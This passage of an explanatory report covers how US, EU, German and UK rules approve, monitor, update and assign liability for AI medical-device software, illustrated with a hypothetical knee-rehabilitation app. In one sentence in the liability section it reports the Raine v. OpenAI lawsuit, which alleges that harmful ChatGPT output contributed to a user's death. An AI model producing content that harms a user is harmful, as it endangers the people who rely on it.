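| Dexcom | Shows glucose data with AI guidance | Prediabetes, type 2 diabetes |
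| Cadence | Helps clinicians adjust medication | Stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | Delivers talking therapy through an AI voice on the phone | Depression, anxiety |
| SonderMind | Supports therapy or medication through an app | Moderate depression or anxiety |

None of the four is in the musculoskeletal area, although the FDA plans to accept up to about ten makers in each area. Cadence's and Limbic's products use generative AI, so Medicare patients may use such devices before the FDA has written guidance on them. Limbic's service keeps a clinician in charge of the AI's phone calls and excludes people with several conditions, according to MedTech Dive.

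The FDA has not yet evaluated whether these devices work for their pilot uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). The pilot's data may not settle the question, because the published requirements do not include a comparison group. Flok's pilot results have the same limitation. Payment by results also gives providers a reason to prefer patients likely to get better. A maker that wanted convincing evidence could offer the device to half of its eligible patients first and compare them with those still waiting.

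### Notified bodies and clinical evaluation in the EU

In the EU, the maker of a device in class IIa or above hires a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, to audit its quality system and examine technical files. No central agency like the FDA reviews ordinary devices. For class IIa devices, the notified body can check a representative sample from each category, so a company with several similar apps may have only one examined closely before release.

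The file must contain a clinical evaluation. The maker sets out what it needs to prove, collects published studies and its own data, judges their quality, and concludes whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A new trial is not always necessary. For example, the maker may rely on data from another company's device if it can show that the two devices have equivalent technical and clinical characteristics.

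For the treatment version of the knee app, a good clinical evaluation would include an accuracy test in recent surgical patients, evidence that knee bend is a sensible basis for choosing exercises, and a study of patients who followed the app's instructions. Studies of supervised rehabilitation and an accuracy test in students would be weaker evidence. The notified body should recognise this, but the law leaves much to its judgement. EU law also counts outcomes related to diagnosis as clinical benefits, so a measuring app may pass without evidence that it improves recovery.

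The manufacturer of a class I device does its own clinical evaluation, and normally no outside body reviews it before release. Companies therefore have a lot to gain from a class I classification under Rule 11, where the boundary with the higher classes is disputed.

### The AI Act and the device reform

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. AI is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. A class IIa knee app would be high-risk, but a self-declared class I app generally would not. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it.

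As of December 2026, those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. The Commission has also proposed a reform of the device rules, which the EU's legislature is still considering. It would move medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly, and leave the Commission to add AI requirements through device law.

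Supporters of that change want to spare makers two overlapping sets of paperwork, since device law already requires risk management and clinical evidence. But the AI Act has more specific requirements for training data and human oversight, both of which matter when no clinician is present. The reform could remove those requirements unless the Commission writes equivalent rules.

Even as it stands, the Act is poorly suited to unsupervised use. It gives some oversight duties to the "deployer", the organisation or person using the system, but excludes anyone using it for personal, non-professional purposes. There may therefore be no deployer when a patient downloads the knee app herself. If a hospital supplies the app, the hospital is the deployer and has to assign competent people to oversee it.

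### Germany's test for prescribed apps

Germany requires a further assessment before public health insurers pay for an app. Under its DiGA (digital health applications) scheme, doctors can prescribe apps from an official directory. The regulator BfArM runs the directory and has three months to assess each application for listing. The app must already have a CE mark.

To get a permanent listing, the maker must show a "positive care effect" in a study that compares people who use the app with people who do not. The effect can be a medical benefit, such as less pain, or an improvement in the process of care, such as better adherence or easier access. A maker without such a study can apply for a provisional listing, usually for a year, if early data make a benefit plausible. Insurers then pay for the app while the maker runs the study. The rules are stricter for class IIb apps, which must show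 a medical benefit in a prospective study and cannot get a provisional listing.

The re.flex knee app failed to get a permanent DiGA listing despite its randomised trial, which shows how far the DiGA test goes beyond device law. The decision concerned payment, so the company could still sell the app. The test probably keeps some useful apps from patients, since a small average benefit at low cost can be worth having. But DiGA is the only national scheme described here that routinely checks whether patients are better off with the software than without it.

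### Approval of the device and of the service in the UK

Great Britain's device rules require much less for most of this software. The maker of a class I device prepares a technical file and a clinical evaluation, declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. An approved body, the British equivalent of an EU notified body, assesses devices in class IIa and above and the measuring functions of class I devices. It might therefore examine how a class I knee app measures a knee angle of 85 degrees, but not the app's instruction to progress.

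The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out how to test products that the existing rules do not suit. A few companies try out ways of producing evidence, supervised by the MHRA and its partners, including the NHS and approved bodies. One product in the first round used a language model to help clinicians find answers in NICE guidelines. Taking part is not approval, and companies must still meet the normal requirements. The programme is mainly useful for showing the regulator where its rules need changing.

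England also regulates organisations that provide care. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects providers of certain kinds of treatment. Flok Health is registered with the CQC and also has a class IIa device. The CQC considers whether a service is safe and well led, how it handles complaints and incidents, and whether it has suitable staff, but it does not test the algorithm.

In this second check, an inspector can ask about things a device review can easily miss, such as who answers an alert on a Sunday, how many patients the software sent for urgent care last month, and what the company did when the software misjudged a patient. But the duty to register with the CQC depends partly on which professionals deliver or supervise the treatment, which is an awkward test for a service run almost entirely by software. A company that sells the knee app as a product and employs nobody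 to treat patients might never come under the CQC.

| Route | Who checks before patients use it | Evidence | Must it show that patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, exempt type | Nobody outside the company | The company's own records | No |
| US, 510(k) | FDA | Equivalence to an existing device, with clinical data if needed | Usually not |
| US, De Novo | FDA | Benefits and risks of a new device type | Depends on the claim |
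| US, TEMPO | FDA, without a review of effectiveness | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Not beforehand; the maker collects data during use |
| EU, class IIa or higher | Notified body | Clinical evaluation | Not always |
| Germany, DiGA listing | BfArM, after the CE mark | Comparative study for a permanent place | Yes, or that the care process improves |
| Great Britain, class I | The company; an approved body for any measuring function | Technical file and clinical evaluation | Not always |
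| England, care provider | CQC | Staffing, leadership and safety of the service | No |

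## Monitoring, updates and liability after release

Suppose 100,000 people use the knee app in a year, and its instructions seriously injure one in 2,000 of them. If one in ten of those 50 injured people reports what happened, the maker hears of five injuries.

These rates are invented, but they show how little a maker can learn by waiting for complaints. Suppose an update doubles the injury rate. In the next three months the maker would expect two or three reports instead of one, but even with an unchanged rate, over a third of such periods would bring two or more. After a year, ten reports instead of five would be fairly convincing, because an unchanged rate would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. By then the update would have injured an extra 50 people.

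### Why injuries go unreported

A patient whose wound reopens may blame the operation or herself rather than the exercise the app chose. If she goes to an emergency department with a clot, the doctors will recognize a known complication of knee surgery and have little reason to ask about an app. She may also stop opening the app, and the maker's logs would then look the same as if she had recovered and lost interest.

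Staff underreport device problems in hospitals too. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this to people not connecting the event with the device, not knowing how to report it, and working in a culture where reporting is unusual. When a patient downloads an app herself, there may be no clinician who knows she used it.

The maker of a wellness product may have no duty to report incidents, because the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on incident reporting for such products. In the EU and Britain, software without a medical purpose also falls outside the device reporting system, although general consumer safety law may still apply. The fitness version of the knee app could therefore injure surgical patients without any device regulator hearing about it.

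### Incident reports and recalls of AI devices

The FDA publishes incident reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 319 concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and 275 concerned Dario, a home blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app.

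So home users do report problems, at least when they can tell that something is wrong. Someone with diabetes can repeat a strange glucose reading or check it on another meter, but the knee patient has no second measurement to compare with her 85 degrees. Babic and colleagues also warn that a high number of reports does not necessarily mean a product is bad, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and Dario's maker may have been diligent about reporting.

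Many of the reports lacked the information needed for an investigation. None included the location of the event, and nearly a third omitted the date. In one case Dario's maker tried several times to reach the user and got no reply, and in another the user refused to help find the fault. The database classified two of the Dario reports as deaths, but neither report gave any reason to think the device was involved.

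The FDA's reporting categories suit broken hardware better than bad predictions. If the knee app overestimates the bend only in patients with heavy dressings, the software still runs normally and each reading looks plausible. Babic and colleagues argue that worse performance for some groups or in new surroundings does not fit the usual idea of a malfunction.

A software recall often means a corrective update rather than the removal of the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recall events, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

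Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Companies that skip validation may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. That could work well for a knee app, whose maker could collect such data within months.

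Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European regulators, and found neither an incident report nor a notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by name and may have missed some, but a device with no reports against it could evidently still have a fault serious enough for a recall.

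The most common problem among recalled devices was use that differed from what the maker expected (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong outputs (10). Trained staff operate most of these devices, and patients at home probably depart from the instructions more often than staff do.

### What makers have to report

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
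| Events the maker must report | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Serious incidents, including those that might have caused death or serious harm | Much the same as the EU |
| Usual deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Faster deadlines | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | 10 days for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat | Same as the EU |
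| Active monitoring | Complaint handling and feedback; formal studies mainly when the FDA requires them | A monitoring plan for every device, and regular safety reports for class IIa and above | Similar to the EU since June 2025 |

Patients can report problems through the FDA's MedWatch or Britain's Yellow Card scheme, but do not have to. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but this helps little if the hospital does not know about the app.

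In all three systems, the reporting deadline is counted from when the maker learns of the event. A company that never asks its users about hospital visits will have less to report than one that does, so the more careful company can look worse. EU and British law partly correct for this by requiring makers to collect data actively. Makers in the FDA's TEMPO pilot also have to report regularly, but the pilot includes few products.

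Under the US rules, user error does not remove the maker's duty to report. The maker may have to report a patient's serious fall even if she ignored the instruction to hold on to a chair. Missed cases are harder to classify. If an app's specification is to flag 90% of clots, one missed clot is not a malfunction. The maker may still have to report it if the resulting delay contributed to a serious injury, but someone first has to link the injury to the delay.

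### Monitoring without complaints

A maker can look for harm directly instead of waiting for reports.

| Measure | How the maker could collect it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed readings | Count refusals by patient, phone model and software version | A phone or update that the app cannot handle |
| Accuracy on a sample | Compare readings with a physiotherapist's at clinic visits | A bias that the app cannot detect by itself |
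| Users who stop | Call a random sample and ask about falls, urgent care and why they stopped | Injuries that never reach the logs |
| Results by group | Compare errors, refusals and setbacks by age, build, skin tone and walking aid | A good average that hides failure in some patients |
| Escalations | Time each alert until a person responds, then check what happened to the patient | Unanswered alerts, and alerts nobody needed |

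Following up people who stop using a tool is probably the most neglected part of monitoring. In the re.flex trial, 28% had stopped using the app by week 12. Suppose 280 of 1,000 knee patients stop, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious complication, including six who stopped. A maker that surveys only current users would find four complications in 720 people, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%. The rate among those who stopped is 2.1%, so calling 100 of them would uncover about two cases on average.

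The maker should also decide beforehand what results will make it act. For example, it might turn off automatic progression on any phone model whose rate of failed readings doubles. Without such a rule, a company with a popular product can keep delaying action to wait for more data.

For generative AI, the FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating pre-release tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for gradual changes in performance. According to Innolitics, the agency also asked whether other software could do some of this supervision. An FDA advisory committee had earlier suggested reviewing chat transcripts and setting up a central database of errors, RAPS reported. The database could be especially useful for home apps because many of them use the same few pose models. If ten makers each received five reports of the same fault, none might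 be alarmed, but the fault would be hard to miss in a database with all 50 reports.

Patients' groups want regulators to track other harms besides injuries. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, which campaigns for patients' rights in health technology, told the FDA that a faulty AI device can lead to extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. She wrote in comments quoted by MedTech Dive that these burdens rarely appear in traditional reporting.

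Some of this monitoring depends on sensitive data. Rechecking a reading requires video of a patient in her home, and tracing complications may require hospital records. EU and UK law give health data extra protection, so the maker needs a legal basis for keeping it and must tell patients what it keeps. An app that analyses video on the phone and deletes it protects privacy better but leaves no video for rechecking readings. The maker could ask a few hundred patients to share their videos, though volunteers may have newer phones and tidier rooms than other patients.

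### How accuracy changes after release

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, an American lobby group, told the FDA that locked AI models may not need monitoring after release, according to MedTech Dive. Even if the knee app's model is locked, meaning it does not change by itself, the app's accuracy could still change as phones and patients change.

A new phone may have a wider lens, which stretches limbs near the edge of the picture, or may process images differently. Stored videos came from older cameras, so the maker has to film people again to test the app on the new phone. An operating system update can change the frame rate, withdraw the app's permission to use the camera or silence its notifications. A silenced warning about a swollen calf is more dangerous than a slightly wrong angle. The patients can change too. If hospitals start giving the app to people in their first week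 after surgery, more users will have dressings and swelling than in testing.

Updating to a more accurate pose model can make an improving patient appear to get worse. Suppose the old version read 6 degrees too high and the new one has no bias. If a patient's knee improves from 82 to 86 degrees in the week of the update, the app will show a decline from 88 to 86.

The update also changes who passes. With a pass mark of 90 degrees, the old version typically advanced patients whose knees actually bent to 84, while the new one holds them back until they reach 90. If the maker's clinical study used the old version and patients did well, the study supported advancing them at about 84 degrees. The maker would have to lower the pass mark to about 84 or produce evidence for the stricter rule.

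If a device includes a chat assistant that runs on a supplier's model, the device maker may not control changes to that model. According to Covington, the FDA's paper leaves the maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and the agency asks how makers can use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Innolitics, a consultancy, recommends negotiating for advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version. Staying on a fixed version only delays the change, since suppliers eventually retire old models. Innolitics has also proposed running the same test every night to catch unannounced changes.

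Lenz points out a gap in the FDA's quality rules. The rules require makers to verify a released product again when they change its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific changes in advance. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

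A plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and it assesses their risks. For example, the maker of the knee app might want permission to retrain its pose model if the app often misplaces the joint on bandaged knees.

1. **Describe the change.** The maker will retrain the model on more videos of swollen and bandaged knees. The output will still be a knee angle, for the same patients and the same use. "Improve the AI" would be too vague.
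2. **Specify the data.** The plan states how many patients the maker will film, on which phones, and who will measure the true angle. Nobody whose video is in the training data may appear in the test data.
3. **Set the tests and pass marks.** For example, no more than 2% of readings may be over 5 degrees too high, and no group of patients may get worse results than before.
4. **Assess the effects.** The maker lists what could go wrong, including broken progress charts and a shift in who passes 90 degrees, and explains how it will deal with each.
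5. **Get the plan authorised.** The FDA reviews it as part of a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission.
6. **Make the update.** The maker retrains the model, runs the tests and records the results. If the model passes them all, the maker can release it without a new submission. If it fails one, the maker cannot release it under the plan.
7. **Release it carefully.** The maker tells users what has changed, starts with a small share of them, and keeps the old version ready in case failed readings or setbacks increase.

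The plan cannot cover a new intended use. It also does not apply to exempt devices, which have no premarket submission to attach it to. In the EU, the maker of a class IIa app must report substantial changes to its notified body, which assesses them.

Testing the pose update on videos with known angles may be enough, provided the new readings lead to the same instructions as before. The maker needs new clinical evidence when a change affects what a reading means or what the patient does about it. Examples include changing the pass mark, extending the tool to hip patients, adding a clot warning, and removing the physiotherapist who checked the programme. A reworded "stop" message needs a new usability test instead.

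### Who answers for an injury

Suppose the app displays "on course" to a patient with a sore calf, she delays seeking help, and a clot damages her lung. Who has to compensate her depends on where she lives and how she got the app.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including downloaded software, now clearly counts as a product. A patient has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as logs. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is probably right.

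The maker stays liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates the product needs to stay safe. Apps already on the market remain under the old rules, but a substantial update may bring an app under the new directive.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A reader had been injured after a column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive still excludes mere information, so it would probably not cover a leaflet with bad exercise advice, but it might now cover an app whose faulty software produced the same advice.

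American law is less settled. State law governs most injury claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. If it is not, the patient usually has to prove negligence. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* cites Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit alleging that harmful content from ChatGPT contributed to a user's death. No physician was involved, so the case centres on the developer.

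FDA clearance through the 510(k) route does not generally block product liability claims, whereas full premarket approval blocks many of them. Makers of prescribed devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, but that defence is hard to use when a patient downloads an app without seeing a doctor.

Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's older directive, and it is unclear whether it covers software sold without hardware.

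Others may share the blame. A surgeon who recommended the app to an unsuitable patient, or ignored its alerts, could be negligent. A hospital could also be negligent if it promised to answer alerts but left the inbox unstaffed over a weekend. An app store that only hosts the app will rarely be liable. Under the EU directive, however, it can be liable if it appears to be the seller and fails to identify the company responsible. A court may reduce the patient's compensation if she ignored a clear instruction to stop, but the court might be more lenient if the app had already told her to stop three times without good reason.

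Winning a case does not guarantee payment. The maker of Instant Blood Pressure could not pay the judgment against it, and a small company with one knee app may also be unable to pay. Health services that supply these apps would be wise to check that the maker has insurance.

### The argument over accountability

The FDA can decide who has to monitor a device, though not who pays damages. Providers and developers disagree about who should do the monitoring. The discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

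In an earlier FDA consultation, the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, said that some members, particularly small rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. That would save both groups' members work and perhaps reduce their legal risk. But the groups are largely right about a tool like the knee app, because only its maker can compare readings across thousands of patients, phones and software versions.

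In a November brief, the American Medical Association assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). This division fits better when a hospital prescribes the app than when a patient finds it herself.

ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, supports holding makers accountable but wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get. In some places that means a wait of months or no care at all, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The comparison is fair when the FDA decides whether to allow a product, but it is a weaker defence against an individual claim, since a patient injured by bad advice might have been safer with no advice.

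Device makers mainly reply that they are already accountable. In the earlier consultation, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for monitoring, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) acknowledges that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI and how. It wants guidance and joint work with the FDA rather than burdensome mandates.

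AdvaMed's argument is stronger for hospital devices than for home apps, because complaints and incident reports are an important part of the existing US system and patients at home file few. Requiring follow-up with users who stop using an app, for example, would duplicate little of what US makers must already do.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It asks the FDA to consider the whole path from output to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the situation is. This is a sensible test. Under it, an app that tells a patient at home that her sore calf can wait would count as riskier than one that saves questions for her next appointment.
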